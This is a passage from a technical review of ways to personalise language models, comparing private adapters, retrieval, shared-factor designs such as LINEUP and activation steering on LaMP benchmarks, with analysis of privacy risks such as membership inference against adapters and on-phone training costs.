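| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Email subject lines, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
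| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The citation task shows one way an adapter can fail. The model has to choose between two papers, so a score of 0.502 is about what guessing would give. The histories contained only the researcher's own papers, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters to write abstracts from titles, which taught the model almost nothing about which paper the researcher would cite. Retrieval could put the researcher's earlier titles next to the question, where the model could compare them with the two candidates.

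Of the seven tasks, adapters helped most with email subject lines. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because FlanT5 had already seen much of the public text in the other tasks, but not these private emails. An assistant's user history is private too, so this is mildly encouraging for personal adapters. Even on this task, though, they helped less than a tenth as much as retrieval did.

History size explains part of the weak result. Salemi and Zamani marked each person +1 if personalisation improved the result and −1 if it made it worse, leaving out those with no change. They then compared the marks with the number of items in each person's history. On five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories. Across all tasks, retrieval showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the right item is harder to find in a larger store. The marks leave out the size of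 each change, so the analysis cannot show how much an adapter gains from each additional item.

Paper titles were an exception, because a longer history did not help. Senior researchers have long publication lists but may not have written most of the abstracts. In 17 of the 18 cases where performance dropped, the person was not the main author of most papers in the history. Ines's adapter could have the same problem if her files include letters her insurer wrote.

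Tan and colleagues' better results are compatible with this. They chose the people with the longest histories, which averaged about 960 items for product ratings, compared with 185 in Salemi and Zamani's data. They also trained the base model on the tasks first, so each personal adapter only had to learn what was particular to that person.

### Other users' data in the best retriever

Salemi and Zamani set out to compare methods that use only the person's own data, but their best retriever, a selector that chooses a ranker for each request, does not quite meet this condition. Its scores are identical to those that Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) had already published in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*. They trained the selector on between 4,821 and 20,000 examples for each task, pooled from many users, and trained two of the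 rankers it can choose from in the same way.

This is a minor privacy risk compared with training the assistant itself. The selector outputs only scores for the available options, so it has no obvious way to repeat one person's email to another. But other people's data shaped its weights, so its results overstate what retrieval achieves from one person's data alone. The best-scoring version also takes a lot of compute to run, because the model generates an answer under each of six options before the selector picks one.

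BM25, the word-matching ranker, is not trained on other users' data. Its average gain on the measures in the table is about 9%, compared with 17% for the selector and 1% for the adapters. Retrieval using only the person's own data therefore still does much better than the adapters in this experiment, though by a smaller margin than the published averages suggest.

### What a stolen adapter reveals

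Whoever trains an adapter in the ordinary way can read the user's history. If the provider trains Ines's adapter, she has no more protection from the provider than with retrieval. The provider could delete her history after training, but would need it again to train an adapter for the next model. Other users learn nothing from her adapter as long as the server applies it only to her requests.

A thief who copies only the adapter gets millions of numbers and no readable text. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA-Leak* that these numbers can still reveal more about the training data than some earlier researchers expected from such a small set of parameters. They tested 15 membership inference attacks on adapters for three open models, including Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The training sets were news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000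 records each.

The attacker in the study has the adapter and the public model it modifies, and can observe all the internal calculations, but does not know the training data or settings. The strongest attacks compared the adapted model with the public one. If the adapted model predicts a text much better than the public model does, the text was probably in the adapter's training data.

Ran and colleagues scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. After three passes over the data, the best attack on Llama-2 scored 0.765 for news, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Without the public model for comparison, the score for medical questions was 0.689. After ten passes, the best attacks scored close to 1.

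The number of passes matters for personal adapters because a developer may go through one person's small history many times. Salemi and Zamani used 50 passes, but they adapted only the attention matrices, which Ran and colleagues found much less revealing. With three passes on the news data, the best attack scored 0.597 when the adapter covered only the query, key and value matrices, against 0.765 when it covered all the main parts of each layer. Neither experiment shows how these two effects would combine in an adapter trained for 50 passes on one person's letters.

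A thief who knew the adapter was Ines's could test whether a particular letter had been in her history. Ran and colleagues did not try to extract text the attacker had never seen, so their results do not show that a thief could recover her letters from the adapter.

Two of the four defences they tested reduced the risk without doing much harm to the model:

- Dropout randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, which makes it harder to memorise individual records. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154, while the model's performance stayed fairly stable.
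- Leaving out two groups of matrices in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position in the text separately, lowered the scores to between 0.620 and 0.654. The quality cost was small for news and conversations but moderate for medical questions.

Weight decay, which penalises large numbers in the adapter, made no real difference. Differential privacy reduced the attacks to roughly chance, but it noticeably worsened the model and made training 7 to 31 times slower. Ran and colleagues consider it impractical for this use. It would also suit a personal adapter poorly, because the standard guarantee covers one record at a time. Ines's epilepsy appears in many of her messages, so hiding the influence of any one message would not necessarily hide the illness.

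### Training without showing the provider the history

Cryptography makes it possible to train an adapter on data that the provider cannot read. In secure multi-party computation, two parties split each private number into random-looking shares. Neither share reveals the number, but the parties can calculate with the shares and combine them only at the end. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined protocols of this general kind and found that some leak.

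Xie and colleagues studied a setting where a company owns an adapter and someone else owns the data for training it. Three earlier protocols hid the data from the company but showed the data owner intermediate results, either the model's internal activations or its output scores. Xie and colleagues showed that the data owner can use these results to build a copy of the adapter. In a test that classified film reviews as positive or negative, a copy built from the activations for one batch of 32 examples gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy built from output scores matched the original on about 94%.

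These percentages make the leak look worse than it is, because three of the four tasks are easy enough that a data owner who trained a model independently on the same examples could match the company's adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs. The leak was clearer on the hardest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the stronger attack reached between 83% and 93%, depending on the protocol, compared with at most 72.4% for independent training.

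The leak passes information from the company to the data owner, so it would not expose Ines's history. If her adapter contained only her own data, having a copy of it would do her no harm. But if the provider had started from an adapter trained on other people's data, she could copy that adapter and test it for their records.

VeilTune, the researchers' own protocol, does all the training in shares and reveals only the finished adapter, which goes to the company. Accuracy was within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training on all four tasks. However, the protocol needs a very large amount of data transfer and time for what it achieves. To train RoBERTa-large, a model far smaller than current assistants, on 16 examples per class, each party exchanged 3.9 TB of data for the easiest task. This took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and would take about 28 hours over a 200-megabit-per-second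 connection.

The protocol also does not protect the data from attacks on the finished adapter, which Xie and colleagues leave out of scope. A provider that receives Ines's adapter could still use membership inference to test whether a particular letter was in the training data.

### Training on the user's own phone

If Ines's phone trains her adapter, the provider needs neither her history nor the adapter. Memory is the first obstacle. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) cites a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters for training a whole model at 16-bit precision, so a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 48 GB. Phones in 2025 typically had 4 to 16 GB.

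LoRA removes most of the memory needed for gradients. Developers also compress the frozen weights, for example to 4 bits per weight, and use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recalculates the others when needed. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) combines these techniques with the aim of keeping memory use below about 1 GB.

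In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) measured complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. They compressed SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to 4 bits per weight and trained rank-8 adapters with three passes over each person's history. With checkpointing, training on 1,024-token examples needed 4.1 GB of memory. The phone has 12 GB, but its operating system stopped any app that used more than about 6 GB. A model with 8 billion parameters could train only on examples shorter than nearly all the records in these histories.

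Training time and energy grew in proportion to the amount of text, at about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. Suppose Ines has 405 records, each of which makes a 530-token example. Three passes come to about 644,000 tokens, which would take 1.8 hours and 26 kilojoules, or nearly half the phone's battery. These estimates agree with the measured run on a history of that size. Training on a history of 987 records used up a full charge before finishing. Much shorter histories, with a median of 36 records, took a median of three minutes.

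The resulting adapters matched those trained on servers and improved benchmark scores even when the prompt already included retrieved items. As with OPPU, however, the model had first learned the task on a server from other people's data.

Training takes so long because LoRA shrinks the adapter but not the model around it. Every token still has to pass through W₀, and the gradient has to pass back through it to reach earlier layers. Checkpointing adds another forward pass. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each of these passes takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token, compared with 65,536 for a forward pass through the rank-8 adapter. Geyko and colleagues found that the frozen model took up nearly all the training time. They also repaired a faulty, unused backward-pass routine in Apple's software, which made training 1.47 times faster and cut energy use by a third.

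Heat was harder to deal with. Within minutes it slowed the phone to about half its initial speed, and none of the pauses the researchers tried made up for the loss. iOS also required the app to stay open with the screen on, so Ines could not use her phone normally while it trained.

Android phones allow more work in the background. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, built a system that trains adapters nightly using the phone's neural processing unit, a chip designed for running models. The job saves its progress after each update of the adapter, pauses if the phone gets too hot or its owner needs it, and resumes later. On a LaMP task, the adapters were nearly as accurate as those trained on a GPU.

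Zheng and colleagues also found that compressing weights to 4 bits, which had worked for SmolLM3, ruined the gradients in another model. Some of that model's layers carry a running state from each token to the next, so small errors accumulate. The team kept the sensitive layers at 16 bits, which takes more memory.

Local training protects Ines from the provider only if the personalised model also runs on her phone. That model will be much smaller than the best cloud models, and she cannot simply move her adapter to one of them, because BA is a change to one particular W₀. When the phone's model changes, she has to train the adapter again, so she has to keep the history it was trained on.

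## Small user codes over parts learned from other people

A private adapter for Ines takes up megabytes of storage and can take hours to train on a phone. Much of what it learns, such as how to set out a complaint, is not specific to her. Several newer designs learn these common parts from the data of source users and fit only a small remainder to each target user. If Ines is a target user, the shared parts are trained on the source users' data but not on hers.

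### Assembling an adapter from other people's pieces

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) builds a target user's adapter from adapters trained for other people. Its system, Per-Pcs, sorts people into 50 clusters by the content of their histories and picks the most active person in each cluster as a sharer. In a real service, sharers would be people who had agreed to take part. The system trains a LoRA adapter for each sharer and splits it into pieces, one pair of matrices B and A for each place where the adapter changes the model. A short extra round of training gives each piece a gate, a vector that indicates which inputs the piece suits.

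To personalise the model for Ines, Per-Pcs runs her history through it. At each layer it compares the activations with the gates, takes the best-matching pieces and adds them together:

ΔW = Σₛ wₛBₛAₛ

The sum runs over the chosen sharers s, and better matches get larger weights w. This step involves no training. Her user state is a list of piece numbers and weights, about 38 times smaller than an adapter from OPPU, which trains one for each person.

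The assembled adapters did nearly as well as private ones on most tasks. On movie tagging, accuracy was 34.0% without personalisation, 41.0% with Per-Pcs and 46.3% with OPPU. However, *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (Kim, Shin and Kim, 2025) could not reproduce the results for product ratings. In its experiments, Per-Pcs was wrong by 0.503 stars on average, compared with 0.291 without personalisation.

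### Generating an adapter in one step

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Profile-to-PEFT, a method that trains a hypernetwork to turn a description of a person into an adapter. The base model summarises the person's history, and the system adds two past items relevant to the current request and converts this profile into an embedding. From the embedding and a label for each layer, the hypernetwork produces that layer's A and B matrices. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, so that the adapted model better predicts what each source user wrote next.

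Generating an adapter takes 0.57 seconds, while training one with OPPU takes 20.44 seconds. The hypernetwork took about 7.5 hours to train, so the method saves time after roughly 1,400 users. Variety among the source users mattered more than their number. Drawing them from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the classification score for unfamiliar users from about 0.508 to 0.560, while adding more users made little difference. A provider therefore has a reason to include unusual people, who are also easier to identify.

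Profile-to-PEFT can discard each adapter after use, but it has to keep the summary and history it generates adapters from. Someone who stole the user state would get readable text, as they would with retrieval.

*PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) does not use other users' histories. A hypernetwork generates an adapter from a description of the task, such as "Generate a headline for an article." A small matrix C is then placed between the adapter's two matrices, B and A, so that the change to the weights is BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the generated adapter unchanged. Training on the user's ten most recent records then adjusts B and C but not A.

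With a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, PRISP tagged 42.8% of films correctly. OPPU tagged 37.3% correctly when it had the same ten records and 50 training examples from other people. But PRISP's paper titles and tweets scored lower than those of the model without personalisation, which had also trained on 50 examples.

### How much of an adapter is personal

*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much separately trained OPPU adapters overlap. It then introduces LINEUP, which fits only eight numbers to each person.

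An adapter changes a layer's weights by a matrix D. For each person they tested, Sui and colleagues used other people's adapters to find the output directions that those adapters rely on most. If the columns of Q are these directions, the share of the person's own update that they capture is

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where ‖D‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in D, which the researchers call the update's energy. The output has 4,096 dimensions. Across four tasks, 32 directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the energy. Random directions captured 0.78%, which is simply 32/4096.

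A control experiment weakens this evidence that people's preferences overlap. Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained new adapters on them. Directions from these adapters still captured 37.7% to 53.6% of real people's updates. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the overlap therefore appears even when the directions come from invented users, and probably reflects the task and the model. Keeping each person's examples together adds 14 to 21 percentage points. Even then, two people's adapters can use the same directions in very different amounts.

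The researchers also tested whether strengthening a direction helped with particular requests. The most useful directions were more consistent across one person's requests than across different people's. But after the researchers controlled for overall sensitivity, differences between requests from the same person accounted for 61.3% of the variation in news categorisation and 82.7% in movie tagging. LINEUP therefore uses both the person's history and the current request to choose its shared parts.

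### How LINEUP personalises an answer

The shared parts include a bank of 32 factors. Each factor is a rank-4 adapter covering the query and value matrices in every layer, and LINEUP trains all of them together on the source users. Personalising an answer for Ines takes four steps:

1. The system averages the embeddings of the tokens in each of her records, averages the results over all records, and compresses them into a history encoding e of 256 numbers.
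2. It computes a score for every factor, s = W_H e, where W_H is a shared matrix. It recalls the 4 or 16 factors with the highest scores, depending on the task.
3. It encodes the current request as x and adjusts the scores to z = s + λW_Q x, where W_Q is another shared matrix and λ sets how much the request counts. It keeps the top four factors and mixes them with weights wₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
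4. It adds a correction Vc to the activations in one to three middle layers. The matrices V are shared, and c is her eight-number code.

Suppose her history gives four recalled factors the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Without the third step, their weights would be 37%, 28%, 18% and 17%. Her request for a letter to her insurer changes the scores to 0.8, 1.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The weights become 20%, 50%, 17% and 14%, so the second factor now has the most influence.

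LINEUP calculates an initial code, c₀ = Ge, from the history encoding e using a shared matrix G. Ten training steps on examples from her history then adjust only the code's eight numbers, with a penalty for moving the code far from c₀.

The code adds little to LINEUP's accuracy. On movie tagging, the shared factors alone raised accuracy from 47.0% to 63.4%. Adding the first version of the code raised it to 63.9%, and the fitted version raised it to 64.5%. When Sui and colleagues recalled factors at random instead of by history, accuracy without the code fell to 49.7%. LINEUP therefore personalises mainly by using a person's history to choose among parts learned from other people.

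### Checking the storage figures

An OPPU adapter in these experiments changes 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096 at rank 8. That takes 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, which matches the 4.19 million parameters that Sui and colleagues give. At two bytes per number, it comes to 8.39 MB per person, compared with 16 bytes for a LINEUP code. Including the shared parts, the totals for 1,024 users are:

- LINEUP: 151.2 MB + 1,024 × 16 bytes ≈ 151.2 MB
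- OPPU: 12.6 MB + 1,024 × 8.39 MB ≈ 8.60 GB

These figures are correct but exclude the base model, which adds roughly 14 GB in either case. LINEUP's bank is as large as 16 private adapters, so the design saves space only from the 17th user onwards.

The 16 bytes also exclude the history encoding, which LINEUP needs for every request. Storing it adds 512 bytes per person, so a million users would need about 0.53 GB of user state, still far less than the 8.4 TB for OPPU.

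The comparison with Per-Pcs is less fair because Sui and colleagues count an assembled adapter of 16.8 MB for each person, even though Per-Pcs can rebuild the adapter from a list of its pieces and their weights.

### Results on LaMP

Sui and colleagues tested the designs with Llama-2-7B as the base model. The table shows one measure for each of the six tasks, averaged over three training runs. PerFit shifts the model's activations instead of changing its weights. The model without personalisation had already been trained on the task with source users' data.

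| Task and measure | No personalisation | Retrieval | OPPU | PerFit | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.645 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| Product rating, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
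| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

LINEUP did best on every task, though sometimes by a small margin. It beat PerFit on news categories by 0.4 percentage points, while LINEUP's results varied by about 0.5 points between runs. The rating test had only 112 reviews, so the lead over PerFit there amounts to about two stars in total.

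Profile-to-PEFT did worse than OPPU on five of the six tasks. Tan and colleagues had found Profile-to-PEFT slightly better on average in their own tests, which used a different base model.

### Why private adapters beat retrieval here

OPPU beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, though only narrowly on tweets. Salemi and Zamani had found retrieval far better than private adapters. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

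The LINEUP tests used a weaker form of retrieval than Salemi and Zamani did, placing one record chosen by BM25 in the prompt instead of four chosen by a trained selector. The number of records can be enough to change which method does better. In the original OPPU experiments on movie tagging, the adapter alone did better than retrieval with one item but worse than retrieval with four.

Like the original OPPU tests, the LINEUP tests also used people with long histories, such as researchers averaging 443 papers each. The Per-Pcs experiments used the same base model and also retrieved one record, but used randomly chosen test users. Park and colleagues, who divided the benchmark the same way, report an average of 144 papers per person. In the Per-Pcs experiments, retrieval beat OPPU on four of six tasks. History length may not fully explain the results, because the Per-Pcs base model had trained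 on data from only a quarter of the users.

Training on a longer history barely improved OPPU's score on headlines. It scored 0.215 after training on a single headline and 0.216 after the full history, compared with 0.186 without an adapter. One headline contains very little about a person, so the adapter probably learned something general that the model hadn't learned in the earlier task training. Some of OPPU's lead over retrieval on this task may therefore have little to do with personalisation.

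Other people's data also gives private adapters a better starting point. Before any task training, Llama-2-7B tagged only 3.2% of films correctly, and training it on source users' data raised this to 47.0%. Salemi and Zamani skipped this stage, but their model, FlanT5-XXL, needed it less because it already scored 35.9%.

Park and colleagues' results suggest how much this preparation matters. With 50 task examples from other people and ten records from the user, a private adapter scored 8.9% on movie tagging, while retrieval scored 33.3%. With all the available data, the adapter scored 44.2% and retrieval scored 43.5%. Both comparisons used the same base model, but the second had both more task training and longer user histories, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

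Which method does better depends on more than the base model. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Tan and colleagues found that OPPU beat retrieval on classification for randomly chosen users (56.8% against 50.7%) but did slightly worse for users unlike those in the training data (52.8% against 53.4%). None of these experiments compares FlanT5-XXL with Llama-2 under the same conditions, so the model could still account for part of the difference. For an ordinary user with a short history, retrieving several records remains the safer choice, and it needs no source users.

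### What happens to the source users' data

For each LINEUP task, data from between 274 and 19,899 source users trained the task-adapted model, the factors, and the selection and correction matrices. All users share these parts, so the source users face the same risks as anyone whose data trains a shared model. Differential privacy could limit what the shared parts retain about each source user, but LINEUP's training procedure does not include it.

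Per-Pcs exposes its sharers more directly, because each piece comes from one person's adapter. Tan and colleagues argue that sharers can protect themselves by contributing only some of their pieces, and found that sharing 20% gave similar performance. Sharing fewer pieces exposes less information, but they did not test what an attacker could learn from the pieces that are shared.

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring leakage. Their system, PriME, merges several sharers' whole adapters and searches for the best mixing weights. It penalises mixtures that give the same answers as the sharers' own adapters. On movie tagging, a strong penalty reduced this agreement by 12% and accuracy by about 3%.

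But agreement is a poor substitute for an attack, because two people with the same taste in films will agree even if neither adapter contains anything about the other. A merged adapter could also produce different tags from a sharer's and still make a sentence from the sharer's history unusually probable. Kim and colleagues found that one sharer's adapter, scaled up or down, could outperform Per-Pcs on this task. If Ines were that sharer, a stranger's personalised model would contain a scaled copy of her entire adapter.

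PRISP does not have this problem with other users' histories. In the other designs, deletion is also harder for source users. If Ines is a LINEUP target user, the provider can delete her history, encoding and code without changing the shared parts, but if she is a source user, the provider has to retrain those parts to remove her influence. The old codes would not fit the new correction matrices, so the provider would also have to recalculate every target user's code from that user's history.

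### What an eight-number code can reveal

Eight numbers of 16 bits each hold at most 128 bits, the same as 16 characters of plain text. A thief could not recover one of Ines's letters from the code alone, but the code could still reveal whether she has epilepsy, because a yes-or-no fact needs only one bit.

A thief who also had the shared parts could run LINEUP on many invented histories, some describing people with epilepsy, and train a classifier to detect epilepsy from the resulting codes. This would work only if the illness affects the code. Training shapes the eight directions to improve answers, so an assistant that often writes medical letters seems more likely to encode the illness than a system that tags films. Someone who already had a copy of her history could also identify a stolen code as hers by repeating the fitting and checking whether the result matched.

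The history encoding probably reveals more. Its 256 numbers come directly from the words in her records, so frequent mentions of seizures and drug names would shift them. A provider that fits the code on its own servers can read the history itself.

The main experiments reported by Sui and colleagues and in the Per-Pcs, Profile-to-PEFT and PRISP papers include no extraction or membership inference attacks. Sui and colleagues say that histories, codes and shared parts still need access controls, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone might reverse-engineer a generated adapter to learn about its user. Park and colleagues call PRISP "privacy issue-free by design" because it uses no other person's data, but that does not protect Ines if a thief copies her own B and C, which were trained on her ten most recent records.

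## Steering: changing activations instead of weights

LINEUP's eight-number code shifts the model's activations, but in directions learned from source users. A steering vector also shifts activations, and the simplest kind needs no training. The system computes it from the user's own texts and adds it to the activations as the model writes. The shared weights don't change, and the user state can be a single vector.

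### How to make a style vector

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced a method called StyleVector:

1. The system takes n records from Ines's history. Each has a request xᵢ, such as the subject of an email, and the text yᵢ that she wrote.
2. An ordinary language model answers each request without seeing her text. This gives a neutral version, ŷᵢ.
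3. The model that will write for her reads both versions. At one chosen layer, the system saves the hidden state h of the last token, which is the vector of activations at that point.
4. The system subtracts the neutral hidden state from hers and averages the differences.

s = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

When the model later writes for Ines, the software changes the hidden state at the same layer for every token it generates:

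h ← h + γs

γ sets the steering strength, and a negative γ pushes the text away from her style. The method assumes that a model represents features such as formality as directions in activation space, so that moving along a direction strengthens the feature.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers. The first is higher for short sentences, the second for small talk and the third for medical vocabulary. (In Llama-2-7B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, without such tidy meanings.) Two records from Ines's history give these differences:

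| Text | Ines's version | Neutral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to her insurer | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Letter to her neurologist | (5, 0, 6) | (1, 3, 4) | (4, −3, 2) |

The mean difference is s = (3, −2, 1). Ines now asks for a soup recipe, and the hidden state at some token is (1, 2, 0). Steering changes it as follows:

- γ = 0.5 gives (2.5, 1, 0.5)
- γ = 1 gives (4, 0, 1)
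- γ = 2 gives (7, −2, 2)

Doubling γ doubles the shift, but it doesn't necessarily double the effect on the text, because the later layers are not linear. At γ = 2, the first two numbers are well outside the range of the four original texts, and the later layers may produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found that too large a γ disrupted the writing.

The third number also rises, although soup has nothing to do with medicine. Her letter to the neurologist used more clinical terms than the neutral version, so some of the letter's topic ended up in her style vector.

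### How well a plain vector works

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On tweets, the model scored 0.251 without personalisation, 0.283 with the vector, 0.257 with retrieval and 0.234 with a private adapter. On abstracts of scientific papers, the vector raised the score only from 0.2056 to 0.2060. Each person's vector took up about 0.01 MB, compared with 17 MB for an adapter, and took 12 to 27 seconds to prepare.

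In tests with Llama-2-7B in *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), StyleVector improved on the unpersonalised model in all three writing tasks but scored below retrieval with four records. On headlines, for example, the ROUGE-1 scores were 0.030 without personalisation, 0.104 with StyleVector and 0.110 with retrieval. A single adapter trained on many people's data, with no personalisation, scored 0.186, so learning to write headlines raised the score about twice as much as either method of imitating one person.

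### Separating preference from topic

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to compute the vector only from the parts of a history that reflect the person's preferences. For each token in a record, their system measures how much the person's other records help the model predict it:

Δ = log p(token | other records, task) − log p(token | task)

The system keeps the tokens whose Δ reaches a threshold, and a language model turns them into a short description of the person's preferences. The system then computes the vector from this description and the original texts.

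Zhao and colleagues tested SteerX on film reviews and Reddit posts by the 100 most active users, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their main measure was METEOR, another score for overlap with what the person wrote. Every personalised method also had two retrieved records in the prompt. On reviews with the smaller model, retrieval alone scored 0.2090, adding a plain style vector gave 0.2099, and SteerX gave 0.2140. On Reddit posts with the larger model, the plain style vector and SteerX both scored lower than retrieval alone.

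SteerX worked better with context steering, which acts on the model's output scores instead of a hidden layer. The model computes its scores for the next token with and without personal context, and the software exaggerates the difference. On reviews with the smaller model, context steering scored 0.2168, and SteerX raised this to 0.2238. However, this version needs the personal text for every request, so it has no privacy advantage over retrieval.

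The filter also removes fewer topics than its purpose suggests. It filters out topics that come up once, but Ines's epilepsy comes up repeatedly in her letters. Suppose the model gives the word "seizure" a probability of 0.01 without her other letters and 0.05 with them. Then Δ = ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1.0 used for reviews, so SteerX would keep the word.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) describes a more direct way to remove the topic. A language model rewrites the same content in the opposite style, for example literal instead of figurative, and the system subtracts the two texts' activations to get a separate direction for each aspect of style. If the two texts have the same content, the subtraction should remove most of the topic.

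### A new vector for each request

Ines probably writes differently to her neurologist and to a friend, and a single averaged vector would blur the two styles. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores separate vectors for each past request. To make them, the model reads the request twice, first with relevant records from the same person's history and then with random records from other people. The system saves the difference in activations between the two readings at two points in a layer, after the attention part and after the feed-forward part. It stores these vectors with an embedding of the text, which serves as a search key.

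For a new request, Fints finds the closest keys and averages their vectors, giving closer matches more weight. If Ines writes to her insurer again, the two differences in the earlier example might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. Their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the weighted average would be (2.5, −1.5, 0.5), with a medical component half as large as in the plain average of (3, −2, 1).

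In October 2026 the same team presented a successor, FleetPilot, which puts retrieved records in the prompt as well as steering the activations (Du, Liu and colleagues, *Fleet Pilot*, 2026). The records can supply facts, while the steering vector shifts how the model uses them. The team tested it on 200 people, and gave the competing methods examples from each person's history too. In the third task, the model had to choose the right web function for a shopping request.

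| Task and measure | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private adapter (OPPU) | StyleVector | FleetPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.182 |
| Paper abstracts, ROUGE-1 | 0.350 | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| Web functions, accuracy | 0.602 | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.857 |

FleetPilot had the best scores, by small margins. Its ROUGE scores and timings are identical, to the last digit, to those published for Fints, even though FleetPilot makes its vectors by averaging over all the tokens of a past response and Fints uses only the last token. The results therefore don't show whether averaging helps.

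Fints also needed very little history. With about six records per person, it scored 0.392 on abstracts, compared with 0.376 for private adapters. Ten times as many records raised its score only to 0.397. This helps new users, but some of the benefit may be general rather than personal, as with OPPU on headlines. Steering added 6% to 16% to response time, mostly from finding the vectors.

### A collective shift and a personal one

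Liu and colleagues looked for this general component directly. For each person, they compared hidden states for requests with and without personal context. The resulting vectors shared a clear common direction but varied around it from person to person. In news categorisation, one direction accounted for 80% of the variation.

Their system, PerFit, therefore learns a collective shift from all users' data, then a personal shift for each user. Unlike StyleVector, it uses gradient training. Both shifts have the form

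φ(x) = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

where x is the hidden state. The matrix R has r rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. Rx gives the position of x along those directions, and Wx + b gives the position where training has found it should be. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by R gives Rφ(x) = Wx + b. The shift moves the hidden state exactly to the learned position along the r directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

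In the three-number example, setting R = (1, 0, 0), W = 0 and b = 4 changes the recipe's hidden state from (1, 2, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The insurer complaint's hidden state stays at (4, 1, 2) because its sentences are already short enough. Adding the plain vector at γ = 1 would have raised the complaint's first number to 7.

With Llama-2-7B, PerFit tagged 63.0% of films correctly, against 60.0% for OPPU, and used 92.3% fewer parameters on average across six tasks. It did slightly worse on tweets. But the collective shift is shared, with the same risks for source users as LINEUP's factors. If the provider trained it on all users, as the published description does, Ines's own data would enter it too. To prevent this, the provider would have to train it on separate source users.

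### Letting people set the strength

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) gave people direct control over γ. They used example answers written by GPT-4o to make vectors for opposite preferences, such as budget and luxury. In computational tests on five open models, stronger steering made the text reflect the preference more clearly, until it began to damage the text.

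They then asked 14 people to plan gifts, holidays, meals and restaurant visits with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Each person used four versions:

- One had a slider from −100 to 100.
- One asked the person to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation and set the strength from those choices.
- One adjusted the strength in the background when the person sounded dissatisfied.
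- One had no steering, so people had to describe their preferences in the prompt.

Bo and colleagues compared people's stated preferences with those expressed in the answers. The correlation was 0.46 for the slider, 0.59 for the paired choices, 0.26 for automatic adjustment and 0.11 for prompting alone. The last two were not statistically significant. The paired choices sometimes went badly wrong. For example, one participant ended up with a strong setting for budget gifts and had to keep asking for more luxurious ones.

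People did not report significantly more satisfaction or control with any steered version than with prompting. When asked which version they would use again, six participants rated the slider highest, five the automatic version and three the paired choices. Nobody preferred the version without steering, although a steered version was more likely to come first because there were three of them. Some participants disliked having the system guess their preferences, and one wanted to be able to edit what it had learned.

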